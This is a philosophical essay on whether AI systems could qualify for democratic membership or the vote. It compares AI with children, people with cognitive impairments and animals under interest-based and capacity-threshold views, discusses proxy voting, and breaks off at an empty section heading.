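# Political Capacity as a Condition for Including AI Systems in a Democracy

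## What it means to require capacity for membership

Political capacity is the ability to form a political judgment and express it as a choice, for example by marking a ballot. Most democracies make it a condition of voting, if only indirectly. They bar children from voting until a fixed age, usually eighteen, and most also allow some adults with cognitive impairments to be denied the vote. The usual justification in both cases is that these people cannot judge political matters, or cannot do so well enough.

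AI systems make lack of capacity look less secure as a reason for denying someone the vote. A current language model can explain what a ballot measure would change better than some of the people who may vote on it, yet no democracy lets the model vote. If ten-year-olds can't vote because they lack capacity, then either the model is excluded for some other reason, or it lacks a kind of capacity that explaining a ballot measure well does not demonstrate.

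The systems at issue are general-purpose language models and the agents that developers build by connecting these models to other software. Developers train the models on very large amounts of text, and the models can answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language. There is little reason to ask whether other AI systems, such as chess programs, have political views. Even with a language model, it is unclear what would hold the vote, since a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once.

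### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

The demos is the set of members who have the right to take part in a democracy's decisions, chiefly by voting. The franchise is the legal right to vote. A law may withhold the franchise from people who belong in the demos, and campaigns to extend the franchise have generally claimed that the law of their time did this.

A democracy cannot settle who belongs to the demos just by voting, because someone must first decide who takes part in that vote, and deciding that by another vote raises the same problem again, without end. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, uses Northern Ireland as an example. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland, while the British government acted for the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred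 a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have thought both of those boundaries arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, but a vote could not settle their dispute because they disagreed about who should take part in it.

The political scientist Frederick Whelan called this the "boundary problem" in 1983. He concluded that democracy cannot determine who belongs to a group, because it is a method by which the group makes decisions.

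One response is to let every people define itself however it likes. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that outsiders might disapprove of a society that disqualified people for religious dissent, sex or race, but had no ground for calling it undemocratic. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, thought this view had absurd implications. Britain would already have been a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and the American South would have been no less democratic for excluding its black population. Sarah Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, agrees with Dahl, arguing that Whelan's circularity problem holds only if democracy is just a procedure. If democracy also rests on a commitment to the equality of persons, then the reasons for having it can give some guidance about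 who should be included.

A referendum among human citizens could not settle whether AI systems should, in principle, belong to the demos. It would record what the present demos wants without showing that the present demos was the right body to ask, and letting AI systems vote in it would assume that they belong. A law that excludes them may be valid and still need a justification.

### Dahl's criterion

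Dahl distinguished two problems that the word "boundary" can refer to. The first is which territory or group should govern itself, and he doubted that democratic theory could do much to answer it. The second, which he called the problem of inclusion, is who within a given state should belong to the demos. He answered that the demos must include all adult members except transients and people proved mentally incapable. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) restated this as a standard that every democratic government must meet, requiring the citizen body to include everyone subject to the laws except transients and "persons proved to be incapable of caring for themselves".

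Dahl's argument in the later book starts from equality, but he finds that equality alone does not justify democracy. Even if everyone agrees that each person's good counts the same and that a government owes everyone equal consideration, a small group could still claim the right to rule by saying it knows better than most people how to achieve the common good. Dahl calls this the claim of guardianship, after the Guardians of Plato's *Republic*, and regards it as the main rival democratic ideas have always faced.

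Dahl has several replies to the argument for rule by expert guardians. A patient who relies on a doctor's diagnosis does not give the doctor the power to decide on the treatment. Governing also involves choosing between good ends, such as preserving a wilderness and keeping miners in work, and expert knowledge is never enough to make those choices. Above all, Dahl thinks that rulers with complete authority will come to abuse it within a few years or a few generations, however wise they were at the start. He adds that it is hard to say who would choose the first guardians and who could dismiss them.

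Dahl rejects guardianship and extends to politics a presumption that most people already accept in private life, that adults may judge their own interests. Law and convention set this presumption aside for children, so their parents act for them. For an adult, only an independent finding, "a judicial process of some kind", can set it aside, because the potential for abuse is so plain. He supports this with history, noting that rulers have neglected the interests of groups without a vote even when they meant them no harm, and he quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint of 1861 that Parliament never looked at any question with the eyes of a working man.

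Dahl includes competence in his criterion, but he presumes that adults in general have it and puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to exclude one. He does so because a state that awards the vote for competence has already conceded half of the case for rule by guardians. If judging well earns people a say, those who judge better can ask why they should have only an equal one, and the argument leads towards rule by the few.

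It is not obvious how much of this carries over to AI. The presumption of competence rests on long experience of human adults, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that would justify presuming them competent or incompetent. Dahl's verdict against guardianship is that nobody "among adults" is so definitely better qualified as to deserve final authority, which leaves open whether an AI system might be. His points about the abuse of power, and about who appoints and removes the rulers, would apply to AI guardians too, and in any case to the companies that build and run them.

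### Four senses of capacity and three of inclusion

Disputes about capacity often go wrong because the word covers several abilities that need not occur together. Four of them matter for membership:

- Having interests that deserve political concern in their own right. A being of this kind is a political patient. On a common view what makes it one is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them.
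- Understanding a political choice and making it. This is political capacity proper, and it belongs to political agents, beings capable of intentional political action or judgment.
- Valuing the position of voter, and so being open to hurt from exclusion. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra calls this the franchise capacity.
- Judging political matters well. This is political competence, and it is a question of degree.

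A newborn child has interests but none of the other three. Someone with a moderate intellectual impairment may find it hard to compare two parties' programmes but still be very upset at being turned away at the polling station. A well-read cynic may judge politics shrewdly but not care at all about having a vote.

Writers on the franchise do not always distinguish these abilities. The political scientist Ludvig Beckman (2007), in *Political Equality and the Disenfranchisement of People with Intellectual Impairments*, reports that one important reason for denying people with such impairments the vote is a belief that they cannot make independent political judgments and so might not vote on their own preferences. This belief is about whether the choice is their own, regardless of its quality. Arrhenius uses "political competence" for the minimum knowledge and rationality someone needs to further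 their interests by democratic means. This minimum is a capacity threshold, above which everyone counts equally. Dahl's guardians appeal instead to a ranking that continues above the threshold.

"Inclusion" also has several meanings. It can mean that those who govern take a being's interests into account, that somebody speaks or acts for the being in the decision, or that the being itself votes. A seven-year-old has the first, some of the second through parents and public officials, and no vote. The guardians in Dahl's story promise everybody equal consideration but let nobody else decide, and much of his case against them is that, for adults, consideration without a vote does not last. Whether this is also true of beings that could not cast a vote if they had one is a separate question. Arrhenius treats it as a distinct boundary problem, using minors, future generations and animals as examples,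 and mentions that proxies might represent them. Proxy voting, in which somebody casts a vote on behalf of a member who cannot, falls between representation and ordinary voting.

Any demand for capacity must therefore specify which capacity it means and what kind of membership the capacity is for. It is close to a truism that a being must have interests before a government need consider them, but the doctrine that it must judge well before it may vote is contentious, and Dahl argued against it in two books. "Require" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a state may exclude those who lack the capacity or that it must. Attila Mraz's doctoral thesis on the franchise examines accounts that base the right to vote on interests which only minimally competent people have, where minimal competence means the capacity to make moral judgments. He argues that such accounts can show at most that a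 state may exclude people below the minimum, not that it must.

### Patients, agents and two imaginary machines

Most theorists who try to solve the boundary problem base membership on a relation between the individual and the state. Under the all-affected principle, the demos should include everyone whose interests its decisions affect. Under the all-subjected principle, it should include everyone subject to those decisions, for instance through a legal duty to obey them. Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg (2022), in *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that neither relation settles membership without a further claim about which beings are patients and which are agents. Discussions of human voters rarely show the need for this claim, because nearly every adult is both.

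The all-affected principle includes in the demos anyone whose interests its decisions affect. Regulation affects AI systems because it governs their use, but whether it affects their interests depends on what an interest is. Anything organised towards a goal has interests in a thin sense, because events can help or hinder the goal. A virus and a piece of software both have interests in this sense, so the principle would include them unless its defenders restrict it to interests that deserve political concern. One proposal is to count only the interest in leading an autonomous life, which requires the ability to form and revise plans. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg find this too narrow. It would exclude small children and people with severe intellectual disabilities, and it would imply that their interests deserve no political consideration, which is much worse than denying them a ballot. They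 prefer to require the capacity for conscious experience, which includes children and at least some animals but excludes software that experiences nothing.

The all-subjected principle leads to a different kind of condition, which depends on what it means to be subject to law. If it only means being a legal person, a legislature can confer that status on anything, as India and New Zealand have done with rivers, and membership of the demos would depend on accidents of legal practice. A stricter reading adds that the subject must be able to comply with the law, which a river cannot do. The strictest adds that the subject must be able to recognise the law's authority as legitimate. People do not step off high buildings, and most people do not commit murder. Both look like mere regularities of behaviour to an outside observer. But someone who refrains from a crime because the law forbids it is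 responding to an authority, and Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg hold that this requires the moral capacity to tell legitimate authority from illegitimate.

They use two imaginary machines to show what happens when a system has only one of these properties. The "experiential machine" is a patient, because it has conscious experiences and so can be harmed, but it has no capacity for political agency. The all-affected principle would admit it to the demos although it could not participate. The "morally intelligent machine" is an agent, because it can reason about laws and authority, but it is not a patient, since nothing that happens is good or bad for it. The all-subjected principle would give it a say in decisions in which it has no stake.

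Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg think a plausible account must require both agency and patiency, because the defense of each principle supports adding the property that principle lacks. People defend the all-affected principle because inclusion gives the affected some control over decisions, and only agents can exercise control. They defend the all-subjected principle because subjection threatens freedom, and only patients have an interest in being free. This argument is persuasive for voting in person but less so for the other forms of inclusion, since a patient without agency can still have its interests counted or have someone act for it. If membership in every sense required both properties, infants would fall outside the demos along with the experiential machine, and the objection to the autonomy proposal would apply again in a milder form.

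The experiential machine has human counterparts in newborn children and people with the most severe cognitive impairments, but the morally intelligent machine has hardly any. A person who can weigh the legitimacy of a government also has a life that the government can make better or worse, so lawmakers have never had to decide which of the two qualifies someone to vote.

The 2022 paper described the AI of its day as narrow and used AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games, as its example of an existing system. Its remarks on what AI could not yet do are now dated, but its conditions are not. Today's language models produce fluent arguments about law and legitimacy, but there is no agreed sign that they have experiences, so if they resemble either machine, it is the morally intelligent one.

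## The view that having interests is enough

A newborn child cannot vote, yet most people would say that she belongs to her country as fully as her parents do. One explanation is that membership depends on having interests that the country's decisions can help or harm. On this view, her inability to vote affects how she takes part but not whether she is a member. She can have a share in political decisions much as a child can own a house that a trustee manages until she grows up.

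In *Against a Minimum Voting Age*, the political theorist Philip Cook (2013) separates the question of whose interests a decision must take into account from the question of who takes part in making it. Arguments about the voting age often conflate the two. Cook holds that a minimum age answers only the second. Children's interests can still enter the decision through an extra vote for their parents, through a children's commissioner, or because parents think about their children when they vote. Cook admits that such arrangements have a bad history. Under coverture, the old doctrine that merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's, the claim that a husband acted for his wife often concealed neglect. Cook treats this as an abuse of the arrangement, since acting for someone means acting in her interests.

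Cook includes in the demos everyone whose interests a decision must consider. Membership in the stricter sense of a right to take part in decisions needs a further argument, which has to explain why an infant should share in making the decision when other people's concern for her might be enough.

### Why the powerless might need a vote most

They argue that politicians neglect voteless groups because they respond to people who can remove them from office. Dahl used this neglect to argue for including all adults, but the neglect did not depend on the groups being competent. If anything, incapacity makes neglect more likely, because adults without the vote can still march, strike or write pamphlets, while infants cannot.

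The philosopher John Wall makes this central to his case for children's suffrage. In *Democratising democracy*, Wall (2014) argues that children remain the poorest and most exploited social group because they have no vote to hold politicians to account with. If they had one, legislators would be more likely to fund schools properly and strengthen the laws against child abuse. He compares children with women before they won the vote, when opponents claimed that husbands' votes already represented their wives. But women won the vote partly by organising, picketing and going to prison, which very young children will never do. A theory that gives representation only to those who can prove their rationality or fight for their share of power will therefore always leave very young children out. Wall concludes that lawmakers owe people representation, whether or not they are competent or powerful,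 because their experiences deserve a response.

The evidence that people are neglected because they cannot vote is weaker than the moral argument. In *Give Parents the Vote* (2025), the law professors Joshua Kleinfeld and Stephen Sachs point out that children are 23 per cent of American citizens and count when states draw electoral districts, although nobody votes on their behalf. They connect this to failing schools, the national debt and climate change. *The Legal Case for Children's Right to Vote in the United States* (Grover, Wall and Chen, 2023) cites work arguing that votes for children would reduce child poverty. But no country has given its citizens a vote from birth, so these are predictions. Poor children also usually have poor parents who can already vote, so the lack of a vote may not explain their poverty. The moral argument does not depend on this evidence, because it needs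 only the premise that a being with no power over a government depends on the goodwill of those who have some.

### Saunders's objection

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, so it leaves no room for a test of agency. The political philosopher Ben Saunders criticizes it for this in *Defining the demos* (2012). Some beings have interests but cannot act politically, so the principle implies that we should give the vote to beings that could never use it. Saunders thinks this shows that the principle's supporters have misunderstood democracy, because democratic procedures are the means by which a people acts together, and only agents can take part in an action.

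Saunders had proposed a replacement for the principle in the abstract of an earlier version, *GPTW: Defining the Demos* (2008). Members of a democracy may impose burdens on one another because each loses some votes but has a fair chance of winning others, and all of them gain from coordination over time. Outsiders are not part of that arrangement, so the demos must avoid harming them, or compensate them if it does. Similarly, my neighbour's conduct may affect me without my having a vote on it, so long as he does not injure me. The political theorist Robert Goodin had treated compensation as a poor substitute for a vote, but Saunders thinks it is what outsiders should have.

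This argument is convincing for people across a border, because a state that dams a river can compensate the farmers downstream without letting them vote in its elections. It is less convincing for beings who live under the state's decisions all their lives and can never join in making them. A government decides what an infant will learn at school, what medical care she can have and who may take custody of her. It cannot leave her alone, so there is no obvious baseline for measuring whether it has harmed her. Someone has to say on her behalf what would count as harm, and that person is already acting as her representative.

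Defenders of the interest view can accept Saunders's reading of the all-affected principle but reject his account of democracy, because they think democracy is also a way of protecting those who must live with its decisions. This disagreement about the purpose of voting arises again when somebody proposes to vote on another person's behalf.

### Which interests count

Without a test of capacity, what is excluded from the demos depends almost entirely on what counts as an interest. The philosopher John Basl uses the term "teleo interests" for those that a virus or a chess program has merely because it is organised towards a goal. Psychological interests belong to a thing because it has a mind. A dog's interest in not being kicked is psychological, and depends on the kick feeling like something to the dog. Writers on the all-affected principle have mostly assumed that only psychological interests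 count, no doubt because they were thinking about people.

There are good reasons for the restriction. When a chess program loses, it fails to reach its goal, but the loss is not bad for the program in a way that should concern a legislature. Teleo interests are also very easy to create. If they were enough for inclusion, anyone could add members to the demos by writing a short program with a goal and copying it. Under the restriction, a government may still protect things without minds, such as a river that people drink from or an AI system that a hospital depends on, but it does so to serve people's interests.

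Psychological interests require some form of consciousness, though philosophers disagree about how much. If only beings that can plan their lives had such interests, infants would again be excluded. The interest view therefore needs a low threshold, and sentience is the natural one.

Of the two imaginary machines, only the experiential machine meets this threshold. It has feelings, so it has a claim to membership even though it cannot judge or act politically. The morally intelligent machine reasons well about law and authority but feels nothing, so it has no claim. Its advice might be excellent, and a sensible government might follow it, but nothing the government did would be good or bad for the machine. Even being better informed than every human voter would not give it a claim, because on this view human voters' claims do not depend on how well informed they are.

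The verdict on the morally intelligent machine depends on the assumption that interests require feeling. Some people think that a being that has its own aims and organises its conduct around them can be wronged when those aims are thwarted, even if it feels nothing. On this view, the machine might be a moral patient. But it is hard to see how to distinguish such aims from the chess program's goal without appealing to consciousness again.

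### Voting on someone else's behalf

If members need not have political capacity, they need some other way to take part, and proxy voting is the most direct. In Wall's version, a parent or guardian casts a child's vote from birth until the child claims it. Wall requires no evidence of capacity from anyone beyond wanting to vote. He adapted the scheme from a 2008 German bill, which the parliament shelved without a vote, and changed it so that the child, not the parent, decides when she is ready. He rejects simply giving everyone a ballot because babies would not use theirs and would have even less relative influence than they do now. Wall's *Proxy-Claim Voting* extends the scheme to adults with dementia or severe cognitive impairment, whom he puts at around a tenth of all adults.

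Wall's rule of giving children their ballots when they ask is much safer for them than for software. A child who asks probably has some idea of what a ballot is, but a developer can program software to ask for one without any such understanding. The rule presupposes that the claimant is already a member of the political community, and whether a machine is a member is the question in dispute.

In *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities* (2009), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes guardian voting for people with cognitive disabilities. She starts from the premise that the law must treat them as the equal citizens they are. The hardest case, she says, is a person who cannot tell a guardian whom she wants to vote for and perhaps cannot form a view at all. Even then, Nussbaum holds, equal respect requires a guardian to vote on her behalf and in her interests, as guardians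 already handle property and contracts. Without this, Nussbaum says, such citizens "do not count". She adds that any ground for excluding them would also exclude docile people and those who know nothing about the candidates.

The philosophers David Wasserman and Jeff McMahan reply to that last point that the grounds are different, because uninformed voters vote badly, while a person without self-consciousness or practical reason cannot vote at all. Their paper *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status* argues that a vote is a decision based on a judgment, so a guardian who votes for such a person does not help her exercise her right. He makes his own decision with her interests in mind. They compare this to moving someone's arm in a way she enjoys, which does not help her move it herself. A voter may also vote recklessly, which a guardian bound to serve her interests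 could never do for her. The objection is weaker for someone who lost her faculties late in life, because a guardian can carry out wishes she expressed earlier.

I find Wasserman and McMahan's argument persuasive against Nussbaum's claim that guardian voting makes people equal participants, but it is weaker against the interest view. If a person's claim to be included rests on her interests, the guardian's vote need only protect them, whether or not it counts as her own act. Wasserman and McMahan accept that a surrogate may be able to represent her interests adequately. They compare Nussbaum with Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who also want trustees to represent people unable to assess their own interests but openly describe this as excluding those people from the right to vote.

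In *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, the law professor Joseph Fishkin disputes the comparison with property. A parent may make a child's medical and financial decisions because these are the child's own affairs, but Fishkin argues that voting is a collective act in which each person must vote for what she thinks best for the whole community. If he is right, a proxy has already expressed her view with her own ballot, and the second ballot gives the same opinion double weight. Kleinfeld and Sachs reply in *What Is Voting For?* (2025) that denying children the vote leaves their interests uncounted when it matters most.

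Most voters probably weigh both their own interests and the community's. To the extent that they vote their own interests, people without a ballot lose something that a proxy could restore. That gives proxy voting some justification, but less than its advocates suggest, because a proxy may also use the ballot to promote her own idea of the common good.

### Who would vote for an AI system

If experts agreed that an AI system was sentient but could not form political judgments, and a legislature gave it a vote through a proxy, the legislature would have to choose that proxy. Each of the obvious candidates has a conflict of interest.

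If someone must vote on an AI system's behalf, the company that built it is the closest thing it has to a parent, and knows more than anyone about how it works. Kleinfeld and Sachs say that parents often define their children's interests as well as protecting them, even when parent and child disagree. A developer could claim the same authority, and would have more of it, since it shapes through training what the system will pursue. But the developer also sells the system's work. A law that limited how a sentient system could be used, or when its owner could delete it, would cost the company money, so the company would have a conflict of interest when casting the system's vote on that law.

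The developer also controls the number of votes. If each running copy has feelings, each copy has interests, and a company running ten thousand copies would have ten thousand votes. It could start more copies before an election. Parents cannot add voters in this way. A rule of one vote per model would limit the problem, but it would fit badly with the view that every being with interests has a claim to be included.

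A user who works with the system every day may notice things that the company overlooks, and has less at stake in any single law. But users, like employers, want the system to be cheap, available and obliging, which could conflict with its welfare. One model may also serve many people at once, none of whom is responsible for it. If the vote came with a subscription, people could buy extra votes.

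A court or an independent office could appoint a public guardian with no commercial stake. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) would give proxy ballots to the court-appointed guardians of adults who cannot vote because of mental incapacity. Doctors and relatives usually also know the person such a guardian acts for, but a guardian for AI systems would depend on the developer for most of her information. She might also control a very large block of votes in elections that decide who governs the body that appointed her. Dahl's question about who appoints and dismisses the guardians applies here with little change.

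The law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos (2025) would give children's votes to the youngest adults, because their politics are closer to children's than parents' politics are. In an area with 150 children and 100 voters aged eighteen to twenty-nine, each of those voters would cast 2.5 votes. This method chooses proxies for their similarity to the people they represent, rather than for affection or legal responsibility. It offers no way to choose proxies for AI systems, because no human group is known to share their interests and no human has ever been an AI system.

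Asking the system what it wants would not settle the matter either. Wasserman and McMahan mention facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person who is typing, and people have long disputed whether the words come from the person or the helper. What a language model says it wants depends on how its developer trained it, so every answer would raise a similar doubt about whether the words come from the model or the developer.

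Limiting the guardian's powers would reduce these conflicts. She might vote only on measures concerning the treatment of AI systems, as some have proposed for representatives of animals, or speak in the legislature without voting. Either limit would make her harder to exploit, but it would also give the AI system less than the full membership that the interest view implies.

### Infants, animals and unknown minds

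The most common objection to the interest view is that it includes too many beings. Infants and every sentient animal in the territory would be members with a share in decisions. Wasserman and McMahan observe that wolves would benefit from proxies who voted against a politician who favoured shooting them from helicopters, but that, as far as they know, nobody proposes giving wolves proxies. They add that ordinary twelve-year-olds have no proxy either, and few people think this insults their dignity.

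Wall would agree about the children and conclude that they too should have proxies, so the argument from consistency works only on someone who accepts children's present exclusion. Animals are harder to accommodate. A defender can say that a mouse has fewer and simpler interests than a person, so proper concern for it does not require giving it an equal vote. This is plausible, but it abandons the idea that every member counts equally. Anyone who ranks members by the richness of their interests will also have to explain why the ranking stops at the human species.

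Protecting interests may also not be all that people have wanted from the vote. A contributor to GLOBALCIT's *Political Animals*, a debate on citizenship for animals, notes that workers, women and migrants sought inclusion to take part as equals, as well as to have their interests represented. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka (2026), who defend citizenship for domesticated animals, seem to take this point seriously. They ask whether animals have a right to take part in collective self-determination so far as it is meaningful to them, and report that most political theorists are sceptical. An experiential machine might gain nothing from taking part beyond the protection of its interests, in which case representation may be enough for it.

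The interest view is harder to apply to AI systems than to animals because it makes membership depend on whether a machine has experiences, which nobody can now establish. People attribute feelings to infants and dogs partly because their bodies and behaviour resemble our own. A language model writes like a person because it learned from what people wrote, so its fluency is poor evidence that it feels anything. The view may be right about what matters, but an electoral official would have no way to apply it to AI systems.

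One reply is that people take precautions against small risks of serious harm, so a real chance that a system can suffer may be a reason to treat it with some care. This argument supports care much better than it supports votes. A government that protects a machine that turns out to feel nothing has wasted a little money, but if it grants votes to a million such machines, it has given whoever controls them power over everybody else.

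For this reason, the most defensible version of the view holds that a government might owe moral patients consideration or representation without owing them a vote. Children already receive some of this. Each of the four nations of the United Kingdom has a children's commissioner, and about thirty countries have set up children's parliaments. The one in Barra Mansa, Brazil, partly controls the budget for schools and recreation. Wall thinks these bodies are useful but insufficient, since they do not give children as much power as adults.

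His complaint would be more serious for a machine. Children have parents who vote and usually love them, and most will have votes themselves within eighteen years. An experiential machine would have an owner and would not gain a vote by growing up. Consideration without a vote protects a being in that position least, but its proxy vote would probably go to someone who profits from it, or to an official who depends on that person for information. It is therefore doubtful that the machine would be better off with a vote, even if it has a good claim to one.

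## The view that a minimum capacity is required

Most people who think that infants are members of their country would not let them vote. The usual explanation is that voting requires a minimum of political capacity. Philosophers call meeting such a minimum a range property, because everyone who meets it has the property equally, however far above the minimum they are. John Rawls, for example, held that people have equal rights because they have a sufficient degree of two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good.

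Defenders of a threshold give several reasons for it, and each reason supports requiring a different capacity, so an AI system could meet some versions of the threshold and fail others.

The reasons also differ in how much they can justify. *Competence and Equality* (Mráz 2016) distinguishes internal from external justifications for denying someone the vote. An internal justification holds that the reason for giving people votes does not apply to some of them. Denying a dandelion the vote, for example, does not restrict its rights, because it never had any. Mráz mentions non-sentient robots alongside dandelions. An external justification accepts that the person has a claim to vote but holds that something else, such as preventing harm to other people, is more important. Internal justifications show only that a state may exclude someone, because the lack of a reason to include her is not itself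 a reason to exclude her.

### A ballot nobody can use

The simplest argument for a threshold is that people below a certain level of competence cannot exercise political rights, such as the vote, in the way that justifies having them, so there is no point in giving them those rights. Mráz calls this the Pointlessness Argument.

Using a vote takes more than the physical act. Mráz thinks well-trained chimpanzees could perhaps fill in a ballot paper, but this would not make them competent voters. A blind woman may be unable to fill one in without help, but her blindness has nothing to do with why people have votes, so the state should help her. The same help would not enable someone to vote if she could not understand that she was choosing between candidates, because the helper would have to make the choice.

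This argument makes capacity necessary for the vote but not sufficient. A tourist could use a ballot as well as any resident, but that doesn't entitle him to one. The argument also gives only a weak reason to require capacity, since giving every infant a ballot that nobody else could cast would be wasteful but harmless.

The argument excludes the morally intelligent machine if a "useless" vote is one that does its holder no good, but not if it is one its holder is unable to use. The machine can compare two programmes and vote for one of them for a reason, so it is able to use a vote. But a vote is normally useful to its holder because it serves something she cares about, and nothing matters to the machine. Its vote might still be useful to the rest of us, as a good adviser's would be.

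### Power over other people

A voter helps decide what everyone else must do, so others can reasonably expect some judgment from her. The philosopher Jason Brennan's competence principle, on which people have a right not to be ruled incompetently, is a demanding version of this idea. Because this justification rests on what other people are owed, it could show that a state must exclude some people, not just that it is allowed to.

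The case for requiring a minimum capacity depends on whether incapable voters would do any damage. A common reply is that they are too few to matter, or that their votes would be random and cancel out. Mráz doubts both claims. Children between twelve and eighteen are a large group even in ageing societies, and a small group can gain influence by forming alliances. Random votes do not cancel out either, because they are spread evenly among the parties while considered votes are not, which helps the parties that are doing badly. Suppose that a party wins 4 per cent of 900 considered votes, and that another 100 people choose at random among five parties. The party's share rises to 5.6 per cent, enough to enter a parliament with a 5 per cent threshold.

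Even so, a single incapable voter does no noticeable harm. Mráz sees a serious gap between the harm a group might do together and the case for taking the vote from any one member. Defenders of the threshold have to explain why an individual should lose her vote over an effect her own ballot does not have.

Mráz gives a different argument, based on political equality. A voter who cannot form an independent judgment may pass on another person's choice, which gives the other person two votes. He thinks this is a reason to exclude people who would only express somebody else's will, but he sets the standard of independence low, since everyone's opinions are shaped a good deal by other people.

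The morally intelligent machine would find independence harder to demonstrate than knowledge. It reasons well, but its developer chose the training that produced its values. Parents shape their children's values too, and a low standard of independence has to allow for that. Philosophers disagree about whether machines could meet such a standard. Christian List holds that a sufficiently autonomous system is a new agent, distinct from the people who designed it, while Elena Popa argues that AI systems will never be independent enough to be moral agents. Even if List is right about a single machine, ten thousand copies with the same training would tend to vote alike, and it would be odd to count their votes as ten thousand independent judgments.

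The argument also does not show that an AI system with the required capacity is entitled to vote, because someone can be capable of using power responsibly without being entitled to a share of it. A retired foreign judge, for example, might vote more carefully than most citizens and still have no right to vote in their country.

### Being able to value the vote

Another kind of threshold depends on what a person loses by being excluded. In *Democracy and disenfranchisement*, López-Guerra (2014) denies that the vote is a basic moral right. He thinks it could be acceptable in some realistic circumstances to exclude most sane adults because they know too little. His example is a lottery before each election that would pick a small group resembling the whole population. Only this group would prepare for the election and vote. Yet he concludes that, where suffrage is universal, excluding all minors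 or all people with mental impairments cannot be justified.

If the vote is a benefit that a state must distribute fairly, a lottery for it can be acceptable while a blanket exclusion is not. The lottery gives everyone the same chance of receiving the vote, whereas a blanket exclusion gives some people no chance. Fairness matters only to those who can lose something by being left out, and López-Guerra identifies them by their franchise capacity, the ability to value being a voter. Many fifteen-year-olds and many people with an intellectual impairment have this capacity, so a rule that excludes either group entirely wrongs those members, even if it wrongs nobody else.

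López-Guerra also denies that anyone has shown that these groups would vote badly. *Claudio López-Guerra*, a review of his book by Pitkin (2015), reports his argument that there is no evidence that they would follow their guardians, take no interest or choose at random, and that a state could find out by letting them vote. He rejects the defence that excluding children is fair because it happens to everyone and ends at adulthood, since unfair treatment does not become fair by being temporary and universal. He adds that even if young voters did some harm at first, the habit of voting could make them more engaged citizens later. Pitkin complains that he never makes clear what counts as a bad choice, whether one that is bad for the voter, for people of her age or for the country. This weakens his claim about evidence, because nobody can test whether children would vote badly without deciding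 what voting badly means.

Only a being with franchise capacity can be wronged by exclusion, and in a state with universal suffrage, having that capacity is enough for a claim to be included. Franchise capacity requires the ability to value the vote, so a citizen who never votes keeps her claim. The morally intelligent machine lacks this capacity because being excluded would not hurt it, even though it could explain why voting matters to people and could perhaps rank having a vote above not having one, as a chess program ranks positions. Franchise capacity requires both understanding and feeling, so the experiential machine would also lack it unless it understood what a voter is.

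### Equal authority for those who can judge justice

Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) gives a more ambitious account of why capacity matters. Christiano holds that a just society must treat its members as equals in a way they can see for themselves. His *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* describes this principle of public equality as the moral basis of both democracy and liberal rights. A democratic assembly puts this principle into practice by giving each person an equal say.

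People need an equal say because of what Christiano calls the facts of judgment. They disagree about justice, live very different lives, make mistakes and have biases they do not notice. If a few people decided for everyone, their mistakes would tend to favour people like themselves. Each person therefore has an interest in correcting other people's biases, feeling at home in her society and being publicly recognised as an equal. Christiano argues that ignoring someone's judgment about how to organise society damages these interests.

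His threshold depends on who has the interests. Mráz reconstructs the argument as follows:

- Children and people with severe mental disabilities cannot elaborate, reflect on and revise ideas about justice.
- The facts of judgment apply only to those who can.
- People to whom those facts do not apply have no interest in voting.
- Nobody has to give a right to vote to people with no interest in voting.

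The scope of Christiano's argument depends on how well people must be able to reflect on justice. If they must do so reliably, the argument could exclude most children, but reliability comes in degrees and there is no obvious place to draw a line. It would also be strange to say that the facts of judgment do not apply to unreliable judges, since they make more mistakes and may have more biases. Mráz therefore prefers to require only the bare capacity for moral judgment, which he thinks someone either has or lacks. Most adolescents would meet this very low threshold, so Christiano's argument would not support a voting age of eighteen.

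Other writers doubt that there is any natural line, because children develop gradually. In *The status of child citizens*, Timothy Fowler argues that the difference in status between adults and children must rest on their capacities, but that tying status to capacities undermines political equality. The threshold view is the usual response to this dilemma. Fowler thinks it cannot account for how people grow up, and would apply the threshold to age groups instead of individuals. AI systems have no age groups. A developer releases new versions whose abilities may differ a great deal, and a legislature that wanted an equivalent would have to decide which versions to group together.

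Christiano's argument also does not explain why everyone above the threshold should have an equal vote. Some people who can judge justice do it much better than others, and the facts that entitle the better judges to a vote do not show that they should have only one. Christiano has a separate argument for equal votes.

For human beings, Christiano treats capacity as both necessary and sufficient for a claim to an equal say. The example of the morally intelligent machine shows that capacity is not sufficient for every being. The machine can revise its ideas about justice, and the facts of judgment seem to apply to it because it can be mistaken or biased. But it cannot feel at home anywhere, and it would gain nothing from being publicly recognized as an equal. People who have the capacity also have an interest in both of these things, so Christiano can infer the interests from the capacity,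 but that inference fails for a being that has only the capacity.

It is also doubtful that being a judge of justice is necessary. Mráz points out that someone who isn't one could still have an interest in correcting other people's biases. Adults' biases affect infants, for example. Infants can't correct those biases, but supporters of proxy voting would say that a proxy could do it for them.

Mráz imagines demigods whose moral capacities are of a different kind from ours. They have direct access to moral truth and never make mistakes. Among themselves they might not need to vote, because they would all agree. If they shared a country with humans, the humans would still have an interest in taking part, but also an interest in leaving decisions to beings who were clearly and publicly superior. Mráz concedes that this could justify different political rights. These rights would depend on the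 kind of being someone is, not on how much she knows, so a lazy demigod would keep her status even if a conscientious human understood more.

An AI system that reasoned about justice as people do, but made fewer mistakes, would not be a demigod in this sense. It would be more like a person with very good judgment, and on Christiano's account such people get the same vote as everyone else.

### Recognising the law's authority

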